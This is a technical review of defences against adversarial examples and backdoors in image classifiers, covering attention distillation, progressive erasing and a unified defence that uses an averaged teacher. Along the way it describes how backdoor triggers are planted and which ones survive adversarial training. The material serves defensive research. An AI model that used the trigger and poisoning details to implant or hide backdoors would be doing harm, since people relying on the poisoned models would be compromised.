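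Lee and Chung prove a version of this for a two-layer network. In their model, robust test error tends to zero when the teacher is uncertain about the unlearnable images, and to at least one half when it is confident about them. The proof makes the strong assumptions that the student cannot use the feature that identifies the unlearnable images and that neither teacher relies on memorised noise. An overfitted last checkpoint probably does rely on memorised noise, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiment with two checkpoints. The argument from the derivative still applies, because it depends on the teacher's confidence, whatever its source.

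Their criterion for a good teacher follows from this. A defender trains one network adversarially, takes its best checkpoint, and collects the training images that this checkpoint misclassifies under attack. The defender then averages the entropy of each candidate teacher's predictions on adversarial versions of those images and chooses the teacher with the highest average. Among 19 public robust models, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robust accuracy did not predict it. In a test with five distillation methods, a teacher with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack and an entropy of 0.059 produced students that averaged 40.68%. A less robust teacher, with 57.71% accuracy and an entropy of 1.882, produced students that averaged 50.59%.

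All these teachers stay fixed while the student trains, so applying the results to an averaged teacher is an inference. It has some support, because an averaged teacher has the student's architecture and recent weights, and should be uncertain about much the same images as long as neither has memorised them. But once the student starts to memorise, the teacher follows within its averaging period, which is half an epoch for ADR and about two and a half for Zhang and colleagues. Training continues for another 100 epochs after the first learning-rate cut, so such short averaging can't by itself keep the teacher near the best checkpoint, as freezing it would. Averaging can work only if the teacher's uncertainty keeps the student from memorising, which in turn keeps the teacher uncertain. The smaller but persistent decline with ADR suggests that this happens only partly.

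Entropy would also be a poor way to compare averaged teachers with different temperatures. A high enough temperature makes any prediction uncertain, even one the network has memorised, and a teacher that is equally uncertain about every image gives the student no useful information.

### Whether attacks transfer to the teacher

A few months earlier, the same researchers, Lee and Chung (2025), had taken a different approach to the problem. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, they studied how the teacher responds to adversarial examples made against the student. They count an example as transferable if the teacher's prediction for it is at least as close to its prediction for an adversarial example made against the teacher as to its prediction for the clean image. An example can meet this definition even if the teacher classifies it correctly.

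The table covers four public teachers and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The entropies come from the 2026 study and the other figures from the 2025 study. The last column shows how much the student's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from its best checkpoint to its last.

| Teacher's network | Teacher, AutoAttack | Entropy on unlearnable images | Transferable examples | Student, AutoAttack | Late fall in points |
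|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 0.872 | 19.9% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 1.582 | 67.7% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 0.198 | 14.9% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 1.906 | 98.1% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

The least robust teacher produces the most robust student. TRADES without a teacher gives 46.46%, so the first and third teachers make the student less robust than having none. The 70-layer teacher succeeds and the 28-layer one fails, which doesn't fit well with the usual explanation for such failures, a difference in size between teacher and student. Plain adversarial training scores only 40.85% in the same experiments, which suggests that the student figures are for the last checkpoint. Much of the harm comes late in training, so early stopping would probably narrow the differences.

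In the 2025 study, Lee and Chung explain the link through variance, meaning how much a student's predictions under attack would change if it had trained on a different sample of images. Students of confident teachers had higher variance and overfitted more. To test this, they mixed the true labels into the 70-layer teacher's predictions. The student's variance rose with the share of true labels.

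Their remedy is to weight each training image by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial example, so that confident predictions count for less. With the most robust teacher, this raised the student's accuracy under AutoAttack to 50.34%, from 44.94% with the best earlier distillation method. With a much less robust teacher that already worked well, it made almost no difference (52.69% against 52.55%), but the student was still more accurate than the most robust teacher's student.

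Lee and Chung didn't measure transfer to a moving average, but it should be high if, as Hwang and colleagues argued, the average stays close to the current weights. But high transfer may be weaker evidence that such a teacher is useful. An average that has overfitted along with its student would share the student's weaknesses, so it could score well on transfer and still be a bad teacher.

The experiment with mixed labels also raises a doubt about ADR's correction, which adds more of the original label for images that the teacher gets wrong. The student probably can't learn many of those images robustly, so by Lee and Chung's reasoning, a softer label would be safer for them. The effect may be small, because ADR's flat predictions keep the margin of most mistakes small. Wu and colleagues didn't test ADR without the correction.

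### Keeping a teacher current by retraining

A fixed teacher can fall behind as the student's adversarial examples change. In *CIARD* (Cyclic Iterative Adversarial Robustness Distillation, 2025), Lu, Pang and colleagues found that a robust teacher performed worse on these examples as training went on. They therefore update the teacher by gradient descent instead of averaging.

The student learns to match an ordinary teacher on clean images and a robust teacher on adversarial ones. An additional "push" term moves its predictions on adversarial examples away from the ordinary teacher's when that teacher is wrong. The robust teacher stays fixed for the first 50 of 300 training rounds, then trains on the current adversarial examples with their correct labels while the student continues to learn from it.

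Lu and colleagues claim average gains of 3.53% in robust accuracy across several attacks and 5.87% in clean accuracy. These gains are for the whole method, including the push term, so they don't show how much retraining contributes. The margin over the closest competitor can be much smaller. Under FGSM, a single-step attack far weaker than AutoAttack, a MobileNet-V2 student on CIFAR-10 scored 59.10% with CIARD and 58.79% with an earlier two-teacher method.

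Lu and colleagues retrain the teacher because they treat its growing trouble with the student's attacks as damage to repair, whereas Lee and Chung found that teachers whose predictions shift under those attacks produce better students. Both could be right if a useful teacher becomes less certain under attack but seldom changes its answer. Retraining on hard labels might still make the teacher overconfident about images that the student can't learn. An averaged teacher avoids that direct pressure because it has no loss of its own and changes only as the student does. But it also lacks the separate correction that retraining provides, so if the student goes wrong, its average eventually will too. These studies include no experiment comparing the two ways of updating a teacher, so this contrast rests only on how each one works.

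## Erasing backdoors without an averaged teacher

In the experiments so far, the students learned from correctly labelled images. A defender who receives an infected model, however, doesn't have the images with a trigger, and the backdoor shows only on those. Neural Attention Distillation tries to erase the backdoor with a fixed teacher. Progressive Backdoor Erasing has no teacher and fine-tunes the infected model on its own adversarial examples. Niu and colleagues later added an averaged teacher to this method.

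### A fine-tuned copy as the teacher

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the infected model, which means training it a little longer on a few clean images. This often leaves much of the backdoor in place, because clean images barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, and so the updates hardly change those neurons. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) used fine-tuning only to produce a teacher. They copied the infected model, fine-tuned the copy on a clean extra dataset with 5% of the training images, and froze it. The student was the original infected model, trained on the same images and labels with a penalty for any difference between its attention maps and the teacher's.

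An attention map shows in which parts of an image a layer is most active. A convolutional layer outputs C grids of numbers, called channels, and the map adds up their squares at each position:

A = F₁² + F₂² + … + F_C²

Writing A_T for the teacher's map and A_S for the student's, the penalty for one layer is

D = ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

and the student minimises

cross-entropy loss + β · (D₁ + D₂ + D₃)

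with one penalty after each of the network's three groups of layers. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so only the location of the activity counts.

The sum over channels matters because a trigger's effect can be scattered across many of them. When Li and colleagues matched the raw activations instead, the ASR of one attack stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. They also argue that the maps pass gradients to backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate. But the derivative of F² is 2F, so a neuron with zero activation gets no gradient through the map, and the neurons must be at least weakly active on clean images.

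Li and colleagues tested six attacks on a small 16-layer network. The first five rows of the table are for CIFAR-10, and the last is for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, attention distillation | ACC before | ACC, attention distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3×3 checkerboard in a corner | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% | 85.65% | 81.17% |
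| Trojan | 3×3 square computed from the network | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% | 81.24% | 79.16% |
| Blend | noise mixed into the whole image | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% | 84.95% | 81.68% |
| Clean-label | corner grid and adversarial noise | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% | 82.43% | 80.34% |
| SIG | wave pattern over the whole image | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% | 84.36% | 81.95% |
| Refool | reflection | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% | 82.38% | 80.73% |

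On average, attention distillation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.04% to 7.22% and reduced clean accuracy by 2.66 points. Fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 37.36%. Attention distillation worked much better with more clean data, leaving an ASR of 35.93% with 1% of the training images and close to zero with 20%.

These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Li and colleagues chose a separate β for each attack, and a real defender doesn't know the attack. Li and colleagues suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. A β of 50,000 reduced clean accuracy by more than half.

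### Which teacher works, and for how long

Li and colleagues also varied which network taught which:

| Teacher | Student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| infected model | fine-tuned copy | ASR slightly lower |
| fine-tuned copy | infected model | ASR much lower, small loss of ACC (the standard method) |
| fine-tuned copy | fine-tuned copy | ASR much lower |
| new network trained on the clean 5% | infected model | ASR lower by more than 80 points, large loss of ACC |

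The new network has no backdoor to pass on, but it is a poor classifier. Five such teachers, with different architectures, had clean accuracies of 61% to 65%. Against BadNets, their students reached ASRs of 3.0% to 4.7% and clean accuracies of 74.5% to 79.1%, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.2% for the standard method. Even with 20% of the training data, using the new network as the teacher lowered ASR by just 0.15 points more than using the fine-tuned copy, and it lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points more.

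A student can retain less of the backdoor than its teacher. Fine-tuning alone left the clean-label attack with an ASR of 75.08%, so the teacher for that attack probably still contained most of the backdoor, but its student's ASR was only 9.18%. Li and colleagues suggest that training the student continues the erasing that fine-tuning began, because squaring the activations in the attention map emphasises the strongest ones.

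This advantage faded when Li and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, because the student overfitted to the partly purified teacher. They recommend stopping once accuracy on clean validation images levels off, at about epoch 5. The defender must rely on clean accuracy because measuring ASR requires the trigger, but the two may not reach good values at the same time. Repeating the whole distillation five times didn't help either, and in some cases ASR rose by about two points.

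### What adversarial examples reveal about a backdoor

In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted adversarial attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, against benign and infected models. A benign model's wrong answers on adversarial versions of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over the classes. A model infected with WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, assigned more than 40% of the adversarial examples to the target class, whichever of the ten labels was the target. The target label was also the most common wrong answer with other triggers, in all-to-all attacks and on the GTSRB dataset.

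The adversarial examples also resemble triggered images inside the network. For each image, Niu and colleagues used the output of the last convolutional layer to measure the distance from the infected model's adversarial example to the triggered image and to the benign model's adversarial example. The dynamic attack in the table gives each image its own trigger.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Distance to triggered image | Distance to benign model's adversarial example |
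|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 2.09 |
| SIG | 0.93 | 1.86 |
| Blend | 0.82 | 1.60 |
| dynamic | 0.75 | 1.64 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 |

Mu and colleagues had instead measured the distance from the triggered image to each model's adversarial example. For WaNet, the distance was 15.85 for the infected model and 48.13 for the benign one, nearly the same ratio on a different scale. On GTSRB the contrast was sometimes much weaker, with distances of 0.87 and 1.18 for BadNets, for example.

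Both papers conclude that adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons. They suggest this happens because a backdoor creates neurons that push strongly towards the target class, and the search for an adversarial example finds these neurons because activating them easily raises the loss.

The distances are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The last convolutional layer feeds almost directly into the class scores, so any two images that the network assigns to the same class tend to be close together in that layer. If 40% of the adversarial examples are classified as the target class, those examples will be near the triggered images whether or not they use the trigger's neurons. The distance from the adversarial examples to ordinary images of the target class would have been a useful control. In the paper's two-dimensional plot, adversarial, triggered and ordinary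 target-class images are close together.

### The theorem for linear models

Mu and colleagues prove a version of the resemblance for a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of pixel values. They assume that the trigger is a fixed pattern P added to images and that the classifier separates all the clean training images by a positive margin. The supplement to *Progressive Backdoor Erasing* (2023) adds that the margin must be large relative to the trigger's strength and the number of poisoned images, and that the adversarial change r must be small relative to the margin. Under these conditions, the component of r along P is at least a certain fraction of r's length. This minimum fraction grows with the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger.

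The bound is too loose to show that r is "very similar" to P, as Mu and colleagues conclude. However strong the trigger, the guaranteed share never exceeds (√2 − 1)/√((√2 − 1)² + 1), or about 0.38. Even with that guarantee, r could be at an angle of 67.5 degrees to the trigger. A share of 0.38 is still far above chance, since a random direction among CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values would have an average share below 0.02.

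The theorem also covers a different attack from the one used in the experiments. Its proof starts with a single change r, applied to all images and chosen to maximise the target class's lead over the other classes. The experiments attack each image separately and don't aim for any class. The theorem therefore helps explain why an attack aimed at the target class would find the trigger, but not why an untargeted attack would push images towards that class. It doesn't cover WaNet or the dynamic attack, because neither adds a fixed pattern.

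### Progressive Backdoor Erasing

If adversarial examples act like triggered images, a defender can use them in place of the unknown trigger. Suppose the target label is "ship" and the defender makes adversarial examples from 2,500 clean images, 250 from each class. If 40% of them activate the features that the infected model associates with "ship", the defender has about 1,000 substitutes for triggered images. Nearly all of these come from other classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks, and the defender trains the model to give them their original labels. This weakens the link between the features and "ship", because features that always came with that label in the poisoned training data now come with every other label. Ordinary fine-tuning can't do this, because clean images rarely activate those features.

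With a clean extra dataset, the method has two steps:

1. Generate adversarial examples against the infected model and fine-tune it on them with their correct labels, which lowers ASR but also clean accuracy.
2. Fine-tune it on the clean images to recover the clean accuracy.

Without clean data, the method draws a random sample from the poisoned training set and repeats both steps, replacing the sample after each round. To choose the new sample, it compares the class scores that the infected and purified models give each training image. Clean images should get similar scores from both models, while poisoned images should lose their strong score for the target class after purification. The method ranks the images by the cosine similarity of the two models' scores and keeps only the top 10% or 20% at first, then about 70% once the model is cleaner. In one run against Blend, the average precision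 of this ranking rose from 0.25 to 0.93.

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Adversarial neuron pruning makes small changes to the weights to find neurons that are part of the backdoor, then removes them.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Attention distillation | Adversarial neuron pruning | Progressive erasing, clean data | Progressive erasing, poisoned data |
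|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 6.53% | 2.17% | 1.66% | 1.09% | 11.30% |
| Blend | 11.31% | 1.60% | 1.81% | 0.93% | 1.16% |
| SIG | 4.14% | 4.59% | 1.27% | 1.39% | 1.76% |
| dynamic | 8.77% | 4.59% | 1.36% | 1.12% | 1.12% |
| WaNet | 12.80% | 8.37% | 0.62% | 0.46% | 0.86% |

With clean data, clean accuracy stayed between 93.01% and 94.32%, less than two percentage points below that of the infected models. Progressive erasing has a small lead over neuron pruning on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on Tiny-ImageNet, where WaNet's attack success rate was 5.32% after progressive erasing, 16.98% after pruning and 27.79% after attention distillation. Mu and colleagues adjusted the adversarial perturbations separately for each backdoor attack, as Li and colleagues had done with β.

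The results for the dynamic attack are identical with clean and poisoned data, in both ASR and clean accuracy. The same is true on GTSRB and in the all-to-all test, so each matching pair of results probably comes from a single experiment and shouldn't count as evidence that the method works without clean data. With poisoned data, the method clearly fails against BadNets, where the ASR is 11.30%. Mu and colleagues explain that this trigger needs only a few poisoned images to work, and the filtering misses some.

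### When adversarial training strengthens a backdoor

Progressive erasing trains on adversarial examples, and this can strengthen a backdoor if the data is poisoned. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) poisoned 5% of the training images by adding a small sticker in the corner. All the poisoned images came from the target class and kept their correct labels. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the ASR from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet.

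Weng and colleagues explain this by the features each kind of training favours. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that small perturbations can change. The network can still use a sticker, which changes a few pixels by far more than the perturbation limit and always appears with the target label. This explanation doesn't fit all their results. They describe a trigger that removes the blue channel from a small patch as a non-robust feature, yet it also became more effective under adversarial training (from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10). The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper questions whether "trade-off" is the right description. It suggests the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that agree with the image's class.

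When the poisoned images have wrong labels, however, adversarial training can block the backdoor. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), the backdoor's success rate was 100% after ordinary training at every level of poisoning, but 0% to 5% after adversarial training with PGD. The loss on adversarial training images rose with the amount of poisoning, from 0.09 to 0.41, which suggests that the network failed to fit the mislabelled images.

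Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, found that whether adversarial training stops a backdoor depends on the trigger and on the perturbations used in training. On CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard patch, increasing the ℓ∞ limit at first made the backdoor stronger. ASR was still 100% at 12/255 and fell to almost zero only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%. Spatial adversarial training, which shifts pixels instead of changing their values, reduced ASR for the same trigger to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Gao and colleagues think this is because the shifts distort the patch.

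A Blend trigger, which spreads over the whole image, showed the reverse pattern. Spatial training failed against it, but ℓ∞ training at 4/255 lowered ASR to 4.56%. Every type of adversarial training tested worked against WaNet. The training perturbations have to be adversarial, since random shifts and random noise that reduced clean accuracy by about as much left ASRs of 45% for the patch and 57% for Blend.

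Gao and colleagues therefore combined ℓ∞ and spatial perturbations. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.44% with this combination and 7.77% with attention distillation. However, the combination had lower clean accuracy, at 81.60%, compared with 88.20% for attention distillation and 94.41% without any defence.

These findings are compatible with progressive erasing on clean data. Weng et al. and Gao et al. trained new networks on poisoned images, so every epoch reinforced the link between trigger and target. When a defender fine-tunes an infected model on clean images, the data doesn't contain that link. Weng et al. also found that a defence which reconstructs the trigger and then fine-tunes the model worked better after adversarial training. For a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, the defence left an ASR of 1.2% after adversarial training and 39.3% after ordinary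 training. However, the adversarially trained network had faced a different version of the attack, in which the poisoned images were correctly labelled.

The objection does apply when the extra dataset contains poisoned images. The first step then turns some triggered images into adversarial examples and trains the model to label them as the attacker wants. Based on Gao and colleagues' results, a patch trigger should be the hardest to remove in this case. Without clean data, progressive erasing did perform worst against BadNets, which uses a patch trigger.

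### Keeping only the adversarial examples that matter

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, made the link between the two attacks more precise. Their backdoor risk is the ASR on images from classes other than the target. Adversarial risk is the share of the same images for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer. If adding the trigger counts as an allowed perturbation, every triggered image that works is also an adversarial example, so

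backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk

A defender can therefore limit the backdoor by adversarial training, but inefficiently. In an example on Tiny-ImageNet, adversarial risk was far above backdoor risk. Wei and colleagues blame this gap for the unstable backdoor risk and the loss of clean accuracy during training. They sort adversarial examples by comparing the original infected model with the model under repair. For a picture of a cat and the target label "ship", the possibilities are:

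| Type | Infected model's answer | Repaired model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| I, shared | ship | ship |
| II | cat | dog |
| III | ship | dog |

Suppose the trigger worked on this picture in the infected model. If it still works after the repair, both models must classify the triggered image as "ship", making it a shared adversarial example. Other types of adversarial example can't be backdoor successes in the repaired model. Wei and colleagues therefore count only shared examples for images on which the trigger originally worked. For the rest, they count all adversarial examples, so that the repair doesn't make images that had resisted the trigger vulnerable. The resulting risk is at least as large as the backdoor risk but no larger than the full adversarial risk.

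The method of Wei and colleagues searches for perturbations that lead both the infected model and the model being repaired to the same wrong class. It then trains the repaired model to classify the perturbed examples correctly, or at least differently from the infected model. The defender needs a small clean dataset but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class. Wei and colleagues report that, in tests with seven attacks, the method matched or beat six earlier defences.

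Assuming that the trigger fits within the perturbation limit is less mild than Gao and colleagues suggest. They argue that attackers want triggers that people can't see, so a suitable limit will include them. But a visible patch can be well outside the usual limits. Changing all 27 colour values in a 3×3 patch by half the full range gives an ℓ2 length of 0.5 · √27, or about 2.6, and the largest ℓ2 limit they used was 512/255, or about 2.0. The method may still remove a backdoor whose trigger is outside the limit, but the inequality no longer guarantees it.

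Ignoring the other adversarial examples also means that the method defends only against backdoors. If the repaired model classifies the cat as a dog, the backdoor has failed, but the error still lowers robust accuracy. A defence against both attacks has to train on examples of all three types.

### A trigger that is itself an adversarial perturbation

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, an attack whose trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three architectures, adversarial training considerably raised accuracy under PGD but did not lower Grond's ASR. Models infected by Grond also lack the prominent neurons that appear in models infected by other attacks. If the explanation by Mu and colleagues is right, an adversarial search would find less in them, but the experiment tested adversarial training, not progressive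 erasing.

If the trigger were within the perturbation limit, every successful triggered image would count as an adversarial example. A high ASR would then rule out a high true robust accuracy, by the inequality of Wei and colleagues. Robust accuracy rose here while ASR did not change, so either the trigger is larger than the limit or PGD failed to find a perturbation that the attacker already had.

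## Progressive Unified Defense: how the averaged teacher is built and used

Progressive erasing needs either clean images or repeated access to the poisoned training set, and it targets only the backdoor. Niu and colleagues extended it into Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), which needs only one small extra dataset that may itself be poisoned, and which also trains the model to resist adversarial examples. They added an averaged teacher, a statistical filter called SPECTRE, and a step that uses the detected poisoned images to unlearn the backdoor.

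### What the defender needs

In the threat model, an attacker with access to the training data has planted a backdoor, and the defender receives the finished model. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target label, but needs an extra labelled dataset. In the main experiments, this is a random 10% of the training data (5,000 images for CIFAR-10), which may include poisoned images. Niu and colleagues argue that such a dataset is easier to get than a clean one, because defenders often can't tell which images are poisoned.

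This requirement is still fairly demanding, because the unlearning step works only if some of the extra images contain the attacker's actual trigger. The defender therefore needs a sample of the data that the attacker poisoned, which someone who downloads a model and collects their own photographs won't have.

A defender who has a clean extra dataset skips the filtering, averaging and unlearning. PUD then consists only of the two fine-tuning steps that Mu and colleagues use with clean data, so its results in this setting provide no evidence about weight averaging.

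A defender can also use PUD during training if they control the training process and have all the training images. SPECTRE first removes suspected poisoned images, the defender trains a model on the rest, and PUD repairs that model using the same remaining images. The repair is still necessary because SPECTRE can miss poisoned images.

### One round of the method

The student starts with the infected model's weights. SPECTRE makes a first pass over the extra dataset, and then each round has five steps:

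1. An untargeted attack on the student turns every remaining image into an adversarial example. The student trains on these examples with the labels from the dataset.
2. The student trains on the unaltered images, which restores clean accuracy lost in the first step.
3. The teacher's weights move towards the student's.
4. The defender compares the teacher's outputs with the infected model's on each extra image and removes the images on which they differ most. SPECTRE then searches the rest for more poisoned images.
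5. The student unlearns the removed images by gradient ascent.

After the last round, the defender keeps the teacher. The extra dataset only shrinks, because PUD never draws new images from the training set.

### The student's loss

In step 1, the student minimises the average of

L(f(x̃; θ), y) + ‖f(x̃; θ) − f(x̃; η)‖²

over the adversarial examples x̃, where θ stands for the student's weights and η for the teacher's. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the second is a consistency loss.

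Zhang and colleagues used a similar loss in adversarial training, but their teacher classified the clean image. PUD's teacher classifies the adversarial example, so the attack can fool it too. PUD gives the consistency loss a weight of 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues raised theirs to 30 on the smaller network.

The consistency weight λ matters most when the teacher is wrong. Suppose an image has only two plausible classes, the correct one and the attacker's target. If the student assigns probability p to the correct class and the teacher assigns it q, the loss is −ln p + 2λ(p − q)². The table shows the value of p that minimises this loss.

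| Teacher's probability for the correct class | Student's best probability, λ = 1 | Student's best probability, λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the attack has pushed the teacher towards the target class. With λ = 30 the student would learn to give the attacker's answer, but with λ = 1 it would still favour the label by a narrow margin. The low weight therefore protects the student from a teacher that still has the backdoor. It also means a good teacher does little to limit the student's confidence, as the first two rows show. So if averaging helps PUD, the benefit may come more from keeping the average as the final model than from the targets it gives the student.

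(The calculation assumes that f gives probabilities. This seems likely, because Niu and colleagues use a different symbol for the raw class scores.)

### The teacher's three jobs

The teacher is an exponential moving average of the students, and each student is added after both fine-tuning steps. Niu and colleagues set the decay to 0.99 for "the first a few steps", so that poor early students soon have little effect on the average, and to 0.999 afterwards. They take these values from Mean Teacher, but that paper kept the decay at 0.99 for 40,000 updates on SVHN.

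The teacher provides targets for the student, helps to identify poisoned images, and serves as the final model. Niu and colleagues cite SEAT and Gowal and colleagues' experiments as inspiration, but in both the average did not affect training. PUD's teacher affects it through the consistency loss and by determining which images stay in the extra dataset. A bad average could therefore leave poisoned images in the data, and the next student would train on them with the attacker's labels.

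### The test for poisoned images

PUD takes its test from progressive erasing and uses the teacher as the repaired model. For each image, the test computes the cosine similarity between the class scores of the original infected model, a(x; θ′), and those of the teacher, a(x; η):

C(x) = ⟨a(x; θ′), a(x; η)⟩ / ( |a(x; θ′)| · |a(x; η)| )

A value of 1 means the two sets of scores point in the same direction. The method removes the images with the lowest values, which should be the poisoned ones.

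Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the attacker has added a trigger to some pictures of cats and labelled them "ship". These invented scores show how the test would treat a clean and a poisoned picture:

| Image | Infected model's scores (cat, dog, ship) | Teacher's scores | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean cat | 6, 2, 1 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.998 |
| cat with the trigger | 1, 0, 8 | 5, 2, 1 | 0.294 |

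For the second image, the products of the scores add up to 1·5 + 0·2 + 8·1 = 13. The two sets of scores have lengths of 8.06 and 5.48, and 13/(8.06 · 5.48) is about 0.29.

Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores. This is useful because adversarial training tends to make a network less confident, and a uniform loss of confidence shouldn't make an image look poisoned. But adversarial training can also change the network's answer on a difficult clean image, which would lower C even though the image contains no trigger.

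The test works less well on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images from the target class. A picture of a ship still shows a ship after the trigger is added, so both models may classify it as one. The infected model might still produce a different pattern of scores, for instance by ignoring every feature except the trigger, but the disagreement should be smaller. SIG, one of the attacks in the experiments, was originally a clean-label attack.

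### What SPECTRE adds

SPECTRE, which Hayase and others published in 2021, estimates how the network's internal features for the images normally vary and flags statistical outliers. It doesn't need a repaired model for comparison, so PUD can use it before the first round, when the infected model is the only network available. Comparing that model with itself would give every image a C of 1.

The two filters also have different weaknesses: SPECTRE misses more when many images are poisoned, and the cosine test misses more when few are. With 500 images poisoned by BadNets, SPECTRE alone found 488 and the cosine test alone found 455. With 5,000, SPECTRE found only 4,259 and the cosine test found 4,941. This is probably because a large number of poisoned images distorts SPECTRE's estimate of what is normal, but also strengthens the infected model's backdoor, which makes the two models disagree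 more clearly. These counts measure only part of each filter's performance, because they leave out the clean images it removed.

From the first round onwards, PUD applies the cosine test and then SPECTRE. Niu and colleagues reason that the cosine test removes most of the poisoned images, which reduces the problem to the size SPECTRE handles best.

### Unlearning the removed images

Progressive erasing discarded the images it identified as poisoned. PUD uses them because they contain the real trigger, which adversarial examples only imitate. In step 5, the student minimises

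−L(f(x; θ), y) + β · Σₖ ωₖ |θₖ − θ′ₖ|

over the removed images, where y is the label in the dataset and k runs over the individual weights. The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent, so the student becomes worse at predicting the attacker's label.

Gradient ascent needs a restraint because it accelerates as it succeeds. With cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to the target class's score has size 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the attacker's label. This size grows from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.90 when p has fallen to 0.10, so the student changes much faster even though the backdoor has already failed on that image. The loss has no upper limit, so unrestrained updates could continue until they damaged the rest of the network.

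The second term penalises movement away from the infected weights θ′. The factor ωₖ is the average size of the derivative of the loss with respect to weight k. As written, the formula calculates ωₖ on the poisoned images, so the penalty is strongest for the weights that most affect the loss on those images. These probably include the weights that produce the backdoor, so β has to be small enough to let them change.

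Unlearning also makes filtering mistakes more harmful. If the filter removes a clean picture of a cat, the student loses a training example and learns not to call that picture a cat. With a clean-label attack, the student unlearns a correct label even if the filter makes no mistake. The ascent pushes the prediction away from "ship" without giving a replacement label, so the model has to learn the correct classes from steps 1 and 2.

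Each round updates the teacher before unlearning, so unlearning affects the teacher only through the next round's student. Any unlearning after the last teacher update has no effect on the model the defender keeps.

### From backdoor removal to adversarial training

Step 1 is the same in every round, but its effect changes. At first it weakens the link between the backdoor's features and the target class, as in progressive erasing. If the model classifies 40% of 5,000 adversarial examples as the target class "ship", about 2,000 images help weaken that link.

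As the link weakens, the attack produces "ship" less often, and the wrong answers spread more evenly over the classes. If the ten classes had equal numbers of images and the attack succeeded on every image, only about 500 of the 4,500 pictures of other things would eventually be classified as "ship". The student now learns mainly to resist small changes that push an image towards any wrong class, which is the purpose of ordinary adversarial training. The defender doesn't have to detect when the backdoor has gone or switch to another loss.

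Even then, the method differs from standard adversarial training. As the algorithm describes it, the attack creates adversarial examples for the whole extra dataset at the start of step 1, and the student then trains on this fixed set. Standard adversarial training creates new examples against the current weights for every batch. If step 1 makes many passes over the data, the fixed examples become out of date, and the student may learn to resist them without resisting new ones.

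PUD also returns to unaltered images in step 2 of every round, which should favour clean accuracy over robust accuracy. The extra dataset is only a tenth the size of the training set, but the student doesn't have to learn to classify from scratch because the infected model already classifies clean images well.

The transition also depends on the filters. If triggered images remain in the extra dataset, step 1 trains the student to give them the attacker's label despite adversarial changes. Weng and colleagues found that this kind of training can strengthen a backdoor when a patch always appears with the target label.

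### How much of the infected model the teacher may keep

The description of PUD sets the student's starting weights to the infected ones but gives no starting weights for the teacher. The consistency loss needs a teacher in the first round, when the infected model is the only network the defender has, so the most natural choice is a copy of that model. A defender could instead skip the consistency loss in the first round and start the teacher as a copy of the first repaired student.

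How often the teacher is updated is also unclear. The published algorithm updates it once per round, after the student has finished both fine-tuning steps. Mean Teacher, the source of the decay values, updates its teacher after every batch. The update frequency greatly affects how much weight the starting model keeps.

Assume that the teacher starts as a copy of the infected model and that the extra dataset has 5,000 images. Batches of 128 then give about 39 updates per pass. Multiplying the decays together gives the infected weights' share of the teacher:

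| Teacher updates | Decay | Number of updates | Share of infected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| once per round, 10 rounds | 0.99 | 10 | 90% |
| once per round, 10 rounds | 0.99 for three updates, then 0.999 | 10 | 96% |
| every batch, 10 passes | 0.999 | 390 | 68% |
| every batch, 26 passes | 0.999 | 1,014 | 36% |
| every batch, 26 passes | 0.99 for five passes, then 0.999 | 1,014 | 6% |

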